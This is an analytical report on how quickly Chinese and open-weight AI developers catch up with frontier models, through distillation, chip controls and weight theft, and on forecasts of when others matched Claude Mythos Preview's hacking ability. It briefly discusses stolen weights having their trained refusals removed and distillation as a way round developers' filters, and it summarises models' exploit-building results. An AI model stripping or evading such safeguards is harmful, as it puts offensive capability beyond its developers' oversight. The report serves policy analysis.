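Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a report on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

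Epoch AI estimates that distillation can let a developer reach a similar level with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. For instance, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on six times less data. Distillation was only one part of the process, so sixfold is an upper bound for its effect.

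Distilling a model requires a modest amount of data. DeepSeek transferred R1's reasoning to smaller models using about four billion tokens of R1's output. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

DeepSeek's smaller models also show that some abilities transfer better than others (scores in per cent):

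| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored less than five points below R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on the science questions. Anyone who tested it only on MATH would conclude that distillation had copied nearly all of R1's ability. This is one way a follower can look closer to the leader than it is, even if its developer didn't deliberately train it for the test.

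If efficiency improves threefold a year, a severalfold saving from distillation would account for most of the unexplained factor in the K2.5 example. The saving can't simply be added to the higher efficiency estimates, because those are based on real models catching up, and some of their developers were already using distillation.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of it in September 2026, and Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither disclosure measured distillation's overall role. Sources disagree about that role, and each side has an interest in its own account. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main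 reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company barred its researchers from distilling rival models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that ByteDance's managers thought distillation would speed up its progress, but it doesn't show by how much.

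Distillation might do less for dangerous abilities than for general ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's weak results in hacking. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot, K3's developer, of distilling Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include few good examples of hacking to train on. This explanation is plausible for K3 but doesn't apply to every follower. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, and Z.ai then improved GLM-5.3's hacking by having the model practise, a method that rivals can use even when filters prevent them from copying dangerous answers.

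### Published ideas and staff who change jobs

Other developers learn from a release that something is possible, even if the leader publishes nothing about how it works. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with an advance and the others then work out what it did. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, it gave only an outline of the design. Within about seven months, a small academic team built a system that scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1's release. Epoch AI repeats an unconfirmed account that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to get one working.

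Leading companies now publish much less. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

Staff moving between companies doesn't clearly favour followers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the leaders can hire from poorer rivals as well as lose people to them. The leaders can also read what open developers publish. Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas come close to making up for a tenfold difference in compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy a working method.

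Even a follower that learned everything about the leading model on release day would need time to train its own. Epoch AI uses three months as an example for a new training run. The formula leaves out this time, so its predictions are too short for a follower that has to train from scratch.

### Extra training on an existing model

Developers who are catching up often build on an existing model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2's base model, and in November 2026 it built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times its size.

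Until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods then let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. This saves a lot because post-training had been such a small share of the total. In Epoch's example, a model with $20 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on the old kind.

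The leaders were improving in the same way, which made them easier to follow. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4 had 29 months earlier. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, but those runs often didn't produce the best models. Other developers therefore had to match models whose training compute had grown slowly, and they could copy the method at low cost. This probably explains a good part of why lags were short in 2025.

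Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that post-training compute was growing too fast to continue at that rate for much more than a year, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs. A follower can't keep up with those indefinitely by retraining an old base model, so this way of catching up may not last. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, is a much bigger project than GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.4, and it is behind schedule.

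### Theft

The formula doesn't apply to a thief who obtains a model's weights. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, and the thief could remove its trained refusals as easily as from an open-weight model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

Stealing a company's methods would help less than stealing the trained model, because the thief would still need the chips, the data and the months to train one. In the formula, a secret that makes training three times as efficient has the same effect as tripling the follower's compute budget. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the follower's compute stays constant, such a secret shortens the wait by about six months.

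Stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief the next model, so the lag would start to grow again as soon as the leader improved. But theft is the only way to catch up that doesn't depend on a release. If a company keeps a powerful model internal, rivals can't distil it, and outsiders may not know what it can do. A thief could still take it, and a government might then learn what the model can do only after someone else had it.

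### Chip controls

Chinese developers have got around American limits on chip sales by renting advanced chips in data centres outside China and by obtaining smuggled ones. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences before overseas data centres can rent large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips to Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two weeks later, says the rule also tightens licensing for five countries where chips are likely to be diverted, most of them in Southeast Asia.

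Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects the compute installed in the United States in 2027 to be about six times all the compute available to Chinese firms if the US does not strictly enforce the rule. It expects the ratio to be about 12 if the US enforces the rule strictly, stops smuggling and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

Doubling C/B lengthens the wait by ln 2 divided by the combined growth rate. If the follower's compute stays flat, that is 3.6 months when efficiency grows tenfold a year, 7.6 months when it grows threefold, and less than three months when it grows 20-fold. These figures are rough because a country's total compute is not the amount used in one training run. A Chinese company, or the government, could put a larger share of the remaining chips into a single model.

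By 2030, the effect depends on how many chips China can make itself. Rhodium Group's ratios are:

| Chinese chip production | Trade-minded US policy | Strict US controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| Grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

If efficiency improved tenfold, strict controls would add more than six months to the wait in the first case and less than three months in the second. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy somewhere between the two is most likely.

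People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Longer gaps between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and all its models came out two months behind, the average lag would be about five months with a release every six months, and about eight months with a release every 12.

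Other open-weight developers would offset part of that delay. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind when it came out, and the rule doesn't limit Amazon's access to chips. So controls on China could lengthen the lag between the two countries by a year but the open-weight lag by much less, if American companies keep publishing strong models.

### Action against distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and there are early signs that this is slowing their rivals. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. An unnamed source told Reuters that the release was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, and that the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is only one source on one model, but the claim fits Epoch AI's view that distillation is the most useful shortcut open to followers.

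If distillation had been tripling what a developer could do with its compute, and efficiency improves tenfold a year, losing distillation would add almost six months to the time the developer needs to catch up. The real delay is likely to be shorter. Chinese developers have turned to Google's latest models since Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. The answers they have already collected also remain useful, though mainly for reaching the level of the models that produced them.

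The chip rule and the crackdown arrived at nearly the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes them as a joint threat to methods Chinese companies have long relied on. Developers that lose compute need shortcuts more, and the crackdown is taking away one of the best.

### Faster progress at the frontier

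The lag can also grow because the leaders speed up. When a leader finds a better method and keeps it secret, the effect on followers is the same as if it had bought more compute. A secret method that doubles the leader's efficiency doubles C/B. By Rhodium Group's figures, that lengthens the wait as much as strict chip controls would in 2027. Faster progress in pre-training would be especially hard to match, because pre-training is the expensive step that followers have been able to reuse.

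AI models are also beginning to speed up developers' own work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This help could make training more efficient for everyone and shorten the time other developers take to catch up. It could also favour the leaders, who have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on.

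*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could speed itself up indefinitely. In the model, this happens only if AI can take over more kinds of research task quickly enough and the research produced per unit of compute also grows quickly enough. The second condition is harder to meet. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the threshold of one, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress takes off in 49% of the simulations. If that happened, the leader's advantage in compute would matter more than it does now, because compute would be used to run AI researchers as well as to train models. This is an inference from the paper's assumptions, since it doesn't model competing developers.

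In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that leading developers' gains from using AI in their own research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Followers would benefit most if AI could rediscover methods that the leaders keep secret. Until AI can do that reliably, secrecy probably gives leaders some extra time.

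## Forecasts of when others would match Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it withheld from the public because it was so capable at hacking. Governments wanted to know when another developer would have an equally good model, and when anyone could download one. Nobody could measure this forward-looking lag at the time, so officials, executives and analysts forecast it. OpenAI released a model at a similar level 16 days later. An open-weight model with comparable skill at long attacks followed in November, seven months after the announcement, which was at the early end of what most forecasters had expected.

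### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

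An attacker with the same model could find such flaws too, so Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use it for defence. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants. By then, the first group had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

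The restriction was voluntary and not required by Anthropic's safety policy, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Other developers were free to release a similar model as soon as they had one. However, Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how the US government soon ordered a scheme for screening selected frontier models.

### The size of the jump

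Anthropic measures general ability with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, to which it adds internal benchmarks. On its chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain of 8 points in the two months between their announcements. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 to 16 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would have taken about six months.

These numbers are rough. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it started. The steepest line, which starts at Opus 4.6, implies a gain of about 11 points. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

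The jump also looks smaller when other companies' models are included. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who converted the score to Epoch AI's public scale. Naam found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but did not represent faster progress for the industry. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the company's old trend.

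The jump in hacking ability was clearer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can build exploits. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview's results for curl, a heavily checked networking tool, contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.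 Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

A forecast that others would soon match Mythos Preview at finding flaws was therefore much more likely to be right than a forecast that they would soon match it at exploiting flaws.

AISI's tests also showed a jump but couldn't measure its full size. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open by how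 much, because the two models solved nearly all of the institute's longest tasks.

### OpenAI's match within weeks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some observers thought the company had a long lead over its American rivals. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was already generally available and that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos Preview.

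GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well on AISI's expert-level tasks, solving 71.4% and 68.6% of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had solved 52.4%. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete the simulated company attack.

However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It later received the version that Glasswing participants were using, which completed the company attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment, which no other model had done.

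Epoch AI reached the same conclusion from its index, on which GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version of Mythos Preview and well below the later one. So OpenAI took 16 days to match the early version, which AISI had tested first, and longer to match the later version, which was the one in use. OpenAI had certainly caught up by October, when GPT-6 Astra was six points above Mythos Preview in Mantell and Stewart's hacking scores.

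OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, and it was not among the organisations with access. The model had existed for longer than that, though. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. The formula that relates release dates to finishing dates gives the technical lag between the two companies:

technical lag = 16 + 42 − OpenAI's delay = 58 days − OpenAI's delay

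where OpenAI's delay is the time between its first internal use of GPT-5.5 and the model's release. If OpenAI also waited 42 days, it was 16 days behind. If it released the model the day it was ready, it was 58 days behind. It's uncertain whether Anthropic's February version was already as good as GPT-5.5, and if it wasn't, the lag was shorter still.

Even 58 days would be very little time to learn what Anthropic had done, train a new model and test it. OpenAI had probably done much of the work on a comparable model before it knew about Mythos Preview. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was getting "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

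Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the model's hacking skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that AISI sees the same pattern across the industry. Every leading company was working on programming and reasoning, so several could reach a similar level of hacking skill at about the same time without sharing secrets. But Anthropic also credits the model's gains to specific advances by its researchers, which it keeps confidential. News of these advances could have reached OpenAI through staff or gossip, but there is no public evidence that it did.

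The US policy group ARI had used this reasoning to forecast that others would catch up quickly. ARI's *After Mythos* argued that because the skill did not come from specialised training, other companies were presumably on a similar path, and several would probably have the same ability "within weeks or months". The report that OpenAI was six months behind was wrong because outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's unreleased work, and one company's announcement doesn't reveal how far its rivals have got in private.

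### Forecasts for Chinese and open-weight models

Forecasters expected Chinese and open-weight developers to take longer. The simplest method was to add a recent estimate of the lag, about seven months, to the announcement date, which gives November or December 2026.

Some security experts expected other models to catch up sooner at finding bugs. Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook and Yahoo, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would do so in "something like six months", or around October. He warned that every ransomware gang would then be able to find flaws and turn them into weapons, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. His warning assumes that the models could also build exploits, which is harder than finding bugs.

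Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 5 May that companies had six to 12 months (until between November 2026 and May 2027) to repair their software before Chinese models equalled Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Four weeks later, when it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic made a different forecast, that in six to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) "many other AI companies" would have models of this class and might release them without safeguards.

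Elon Musk put the date in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

Government agencies were less specific. AISI thought other developers would probably build models with these abilities, but gave no date. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June, the heads of its members' cyber security agencies jointly warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

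This passage doesn't mention open-weight models or China. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interpreted the statement as a forecast that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year. It also noted that the agencies cited no secret sources or methods, so readers couldn't tell whether the conclusion rested on intelligence or public evidence.

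In July, just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, scaling01 made the most explicit calculation, which concerned general ability, not hacking. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's public index, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, and that K3 scored about 155.5. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, it would need roughly five months to gain the remaining 5.5 points. A trend line through all of Moonshot's leading models reached 161 on 23 December 2026, one through Z.ai's reached it on 31 December, and one through the best Chinese models from any company reached it on 7 March 2027.

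scaling01 also gave 90% intervals for these dates. They ran from 7 November to 22 February for Moonshot, from 24 October to 21 April for Z.ai, and from 28 December to 18 June for the Chinese trend as a whole. They cover uncertainty about the trend lines but hold Mythos Preview's score at 161. If the true score was 158, Moonshot would have reached it about two and a half months sooner.

A Chinese commentator quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* doubted that others would catch up soon, calling the idea an "illusory assumption" based on the past three years. The commentator thought the commercial situation was new because outsiders couldn't immediately use the model through an API (the interface that other companies' software connects to). One sensible argument for this view is that followers can't distil a model they can't query.

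In October, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser under President Biden, estimated the American lead over China at "six months or so". The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan credited the lead largely to chips. He said that China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the US was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

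Sullivan was describing the present lead, not forecasting when others would match Mythos Preview. But the event, on 5 October, came two days short of six months after Anthropic announced the model. If the estimate was right, and the lead in hacking was the same as the general lead, Chinese developers were just reaching the level of Mythos Preview by then.

### When an open-weight model caught up

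Journalists and companies reported several times that a Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview before the evidence supported such a claim. On 30 June, Mallett (2026) wrote in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* that a new Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting flaws. In July, AISI reported that no open-weight model it had tested matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 at hacking.

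Kimi K3 caused a similar misunderstanding later that month. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared its release with Amodei's May forecast and treated the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. K3 rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, but Amodei's forecast was about dangerous hacking abilities, and K3 was still far behind in those.

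The case that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview was stronger. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 30 September that Anthropic's researchers had tested GLM-5.3 and found it could build complete exploits. But GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on the index that Barry used in October.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes Moonshot's K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In this direct government test, AISI ran both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

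Mythos 5 is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. For example, it succeeded 36.7% of the time in multi-stage attacks designed by the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. An open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5 in long attacks has therefore very probably caught up with Mythos Preview in them too.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and, by Raschka's dating, published the weights on 4 November. The length of the lag depends on which event starts the clock:

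| Event | Days until K3.1 Pro's weights | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using an early Mythos Preview (24 February) | 253 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | 211 | 6.9 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 195 | 6.4 |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5 (9 June) | 148 | 4.9 |

AISI concluded that the gap has "broadly held" since July, when it estimated four to seven months. AISI's new comparison is with Mythos 5, so it corresponds to the 4.9 months in the last row. The forecasts were about Mythos Preview, so they are comparable to the 6.9 months from its announcement.

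AISI's result doesn't show that K3.1 Pro can do everything Mythos Preview can. The new tests involve breaking through a network, while the best evidence for Mythos Preview's jump in ability came from building exploits for well-defended software. K3 did not take full control in any of the 41 browser tasks in July, so K3.1 Pro would need to have improved enormously on K3 in a few months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

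K3.1 Pro may also have matched Mythos Preview in general ability. On the Progress Index that Raschka used, it outscored every closed model released before September, including Claude Fable 5. scaling01 gives Fable 5 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's index, one point below the estimate for Mythos Preview. But the Progress Index produces shorter lags than other measures, and a model that does well on it won't necessarily score 161 on Epoch AI's index.

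### How the forecasts did

If AISI's comparison counts as a match, the date to predict was October 2026 for a Chinese model and 4 November for one that anyone could download. These are the forecasts that named a period:

| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos | Open-weight models catch up in finding bugs | About October 2026 |
| Seven-month extrapolation | Others match Mythos Preview | November or December 2026 |
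| Amodei | Chinese models equal Mythos | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| Anthropic | Many other companies have such models | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| scaling01, Moonshot's trend | Moonshot equals it in general ability | 23 December 2026 |
| scaling01, Chinese trend | China equals it in general ability | 7 March 2027 |
| Musk | Others match Mythos Preview | January to March 2027 |

The seven-month extrapolation did best. Counted from 7 April, it pointed to 7 November, three days after Moonshot published the weights.

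Amodei's range began slightly late, on 5 November, the day after the weights appeared and some weeks after the model's first release. Its midpoint was in February. A defender who planned on the first date would have been little affected by the error, but one who planned on the midpoint would have been three months late. By the same test, Musk's forecast was at least two months late, and Tang was right that matching Mythos wouldn't take as long as Musk predicted.

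Stamos was about right on timing, but it's hard to say when what he predicted happened. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. By that standard, open-weight models had partly caught up before Stamos spoke. In August, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but Epoch AI considers that benchmark nearly solved.

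AISI's tests can't show whether scaling01's forecasts were right, because the forecasts concern general ability. If K3.1 Pro did reach Mythos Preview's general level in November, the date forecast from Moonshot's trend was seven weeks too late and the date from the Chinese trend was four months too late. That would be a reason to forecast from the fastest developer's trend, since only one developer has to catch up. However, the fastest of several developers may just have had a lucky run.

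If CyberScoop's interpretation is right, the Five Eyes warning was correct, because the match came less than five months later. But "months, not years" would also have been correct if the match had come in summer 2027. Companies could tell from the warning that they should hurry, but not which repairs they had time to finish.

The extrapolation's success is a little surprising, because other developers should take longer to match a model that jumps ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, but K3.1 Pro took seven.

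Open-weight developers may have sped up as well. They had access to the same general improvements in programming that helped Anthropic and OpenAI, and from June Moonshot could study the answers of Fable 5, which the US government accuses it of distilling. The jump may also have been smaller than it looked. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, Mythos Preview was three months ahead of the trend, so a developer four months behind the trend would have caught up in seven months without speeding up. Or K3.1 Pro might be unusually good at the kind of attack AISI tested. The available results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

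The extrapolation also depended on choosing the right lag. Estimates from the year around the announcement ranged from about three months (Epoch AI's average for general ability in October 2025) to ten months (the top of AISI's range for hacking in 2025). Adding these lags to 7 April gives dates from July 2026 to February 2027. Seven months was a reasonable choice because it was AISI's estimate for long attacks, the ability in which K3.1 Pro later caught up. But AISI published that estimate only in July, and warned against using it for this kind of forecast.

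One correct forecast is also weak evidence for a method. Suppose one method is right nine times out of ten and another half the time. A single success is only 1.8 times as likely under the better method, so it does little to show which method produced it. The forecasts provide few independent tests, because they all concern the same model and a single release by Moonshot decided most of them.

The case better illustrates how much the time to match a single model can vary between developers. A competitor reached a similar level in just over two weeks and an open-weight developer in about seven months, so a forecast of when "others" would match Mythos Preview could have been right or half a year off, depending on which developers it meant. Anthropic's forecast for "many other AI companies" remains open until June 2027.

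## How much time the lag leaves governments

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but governments had less time than that to prepare. They first had to learn what Mythos Preview could do, choose a response and put it into effect. The US government's scheme for reviewing such models was due almost four months after the announcement. Two days before Moonshot published the weights, maintainers of open-source software had still patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

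### From lag to preparation time

AISI calls the whole lag a preparation time, but a government can use only part of it. It loses time while it tests the model, decides what to do and carries out the decision. It gains time if the developer gives it access before release. So

preparation time = lag + warning − time to test − time to decide − time to carry out

The result is how long the response is in place before an open-weight model offers the same ability. If it is negative, the response comes too late for that ability, though it may still help with the next one.

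Only a warning from the leading developer adds to the time governments have. Followers sometimes give notice too. Moonshot launched K3 eleven days before it planned to publish the weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If the lag is measured until the weights are published, it already includes those days. But the notice lets defenders know when the lag will end, which nobody could otherwise know in advance.

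### How long tests, reviews and laws take

Testing is fairly quick. CAISI published its assessment of V4 Pro a week after the model's release, and AISI had results for GPT-5.5 within a week. More thorough tests take about a month. AISI's comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 appeared 34 days after Moonshot published the weights. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 is dated 17 September, which is 34 days after Z.ai announced the model.

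To prepare during the lag, a government also needs access to the model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, says the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place in Project Glasswing. Governments without a close relationship with the developer therefore have less time to prepare, even though the lag is the same for everyone.

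The US government has tried to get more warning. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that sets up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities and rules out compulsory licensing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". These partners receive the model before the public does, so the government could have more than 30 days' warning of a public release.

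An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the shorter period to objections from industry, and PBS suggests that companies in a fast-moving market might have found a longer one too burdensome. The pace of releases supports this explanation. According to R&D World, one tracker put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a company would often have had its next model ready before a 90-day review ended.

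That pace also makes the lag harder for governments to use. A company that releases a model every 49 days releases two to four more in four to seven months. A government that takes longer than 49 days to deal with each one will fall behind unless it works on several at once.

Officials can decide within days when they already have the power to act. CEPS reports that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, and that the US government ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide three days after Fable 5's release. The US order could work because Anthropic ran both models itself, whereas anyone could still download DeepSeek's weights after Italy's ban.

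Designing a new scheme takes months. The US order came 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The deadline is 116 days after the announcement.

Laws take much longer. California legislators introduced SB 53, a law on frontier developers, in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. That took about 12 months, or 1.7 to 3 times a lag of four to seven months. New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months, from its introduction in March 2025 through its signature that December to its start date in January 2027, or 3 to 5.5 times the lag. CEPS says Europe spent four years building its AI rules, which is 7 to 12 times the lag.

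The table shows what remains of a lag of 120 or 210 days (about four or seven months) after three kinds of response. All figures are in days:

| Response | Warning | Test and decide | Carry out | Left of 120 days | Left of 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent order with early access | 30 | 10 | 60 | 80 | 170 |
| US review scheme of 2026 | 0 | 56 | 60 | 4 | 94 |
| New law on California's timetable | 0 | 270 | 90 | −240 | −150 |

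The first row is hypothetical and combines the full 30 days' warning, a week of testing, a three-day decision and the 60 days that the US order gave agencies. The second row uses the actual dates. K3.1 Pro's weights were released 211 days after Mythos Preview was announced, about three months after the scheme's deadline. If the lag had been four months, the deadline would have come four days before the release.

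A government can respond to a particular model within the lag using powers it already has, but it can't pass a new law in that time unless it moves much faster than California did. If the law is already in force when the model appears, the government doesn't need any of the lag to pass it. How long a response takes also depends on which steps the government can do at the same time. For example, it can start preparing a response while the tests are still running.

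A government has to decide before it knows how long the lag will be. A government that plans for seven months could respond three months late if an open-weight model arrives after four. If it plans for four months and has seven, it acts sooner than necessary, which usually does less harm.

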